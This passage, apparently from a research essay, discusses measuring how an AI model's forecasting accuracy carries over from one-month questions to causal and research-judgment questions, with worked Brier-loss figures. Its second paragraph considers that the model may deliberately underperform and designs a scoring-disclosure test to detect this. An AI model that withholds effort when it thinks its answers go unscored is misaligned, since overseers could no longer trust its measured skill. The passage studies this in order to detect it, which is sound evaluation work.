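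Suppose training lowers the average Brier loss from 0.20 to 0.17 on new one-month questions, and from 0.22 to 0.21 on three-year causal questions. The gains are 0.03 and 0.01, so a third of the improvement carried over. By the earlier formula, detecting a difference of 0.02 between two gains takes about 390 questions in each group, assuming a standard deviation of 0.10. The developer should ask for full ranges as well as yes-or-no probabilities, because of the reversal Merrill and colleagues found.

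A smaller gain could mean that the questions are harder or that the model isn't trying. To find out which, the developer can randomly split the questions in each group in half and tell the model that it will definitely score the answers to one half and definitely won't score the others. It should then score both halves for the study, but train only on scores from the half it promised to score. If the model is equally accurate on both halves, lack of effort is probably not the problem. However, the developer would be lying about the second half, which could damage the credibility that recursive forecasting depends on. A more honest version would tell the model the true chance that each answer will be scored, such as 90% for some questions and 2% for others, and check whether accuracy rises with that chance.

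Freeciv would be a quick place to start, since questions about any horizon or any change to the game can resolve within hours. Registered trials like the ones Vivalt used could supply real causal questions within months. Judgments about research are the hardest group to fill, because funding even a few dozen ideas costs a lot and assessors may still disagree about the results.

No version of the test can include questions that have no chance of resolving, so the developer has to extrapolate from the most similar groups of questions it could score. If accuracy falls only gradually from ordinary questions to causal ones and then to judgments about research ideas, the developer can reasonably expect some skill on questions a little beyond the last group. But a good record on next month's news is little reason to believe the model about a research agenda if its accuracy drops sharply as soon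 as the questions become conditional.
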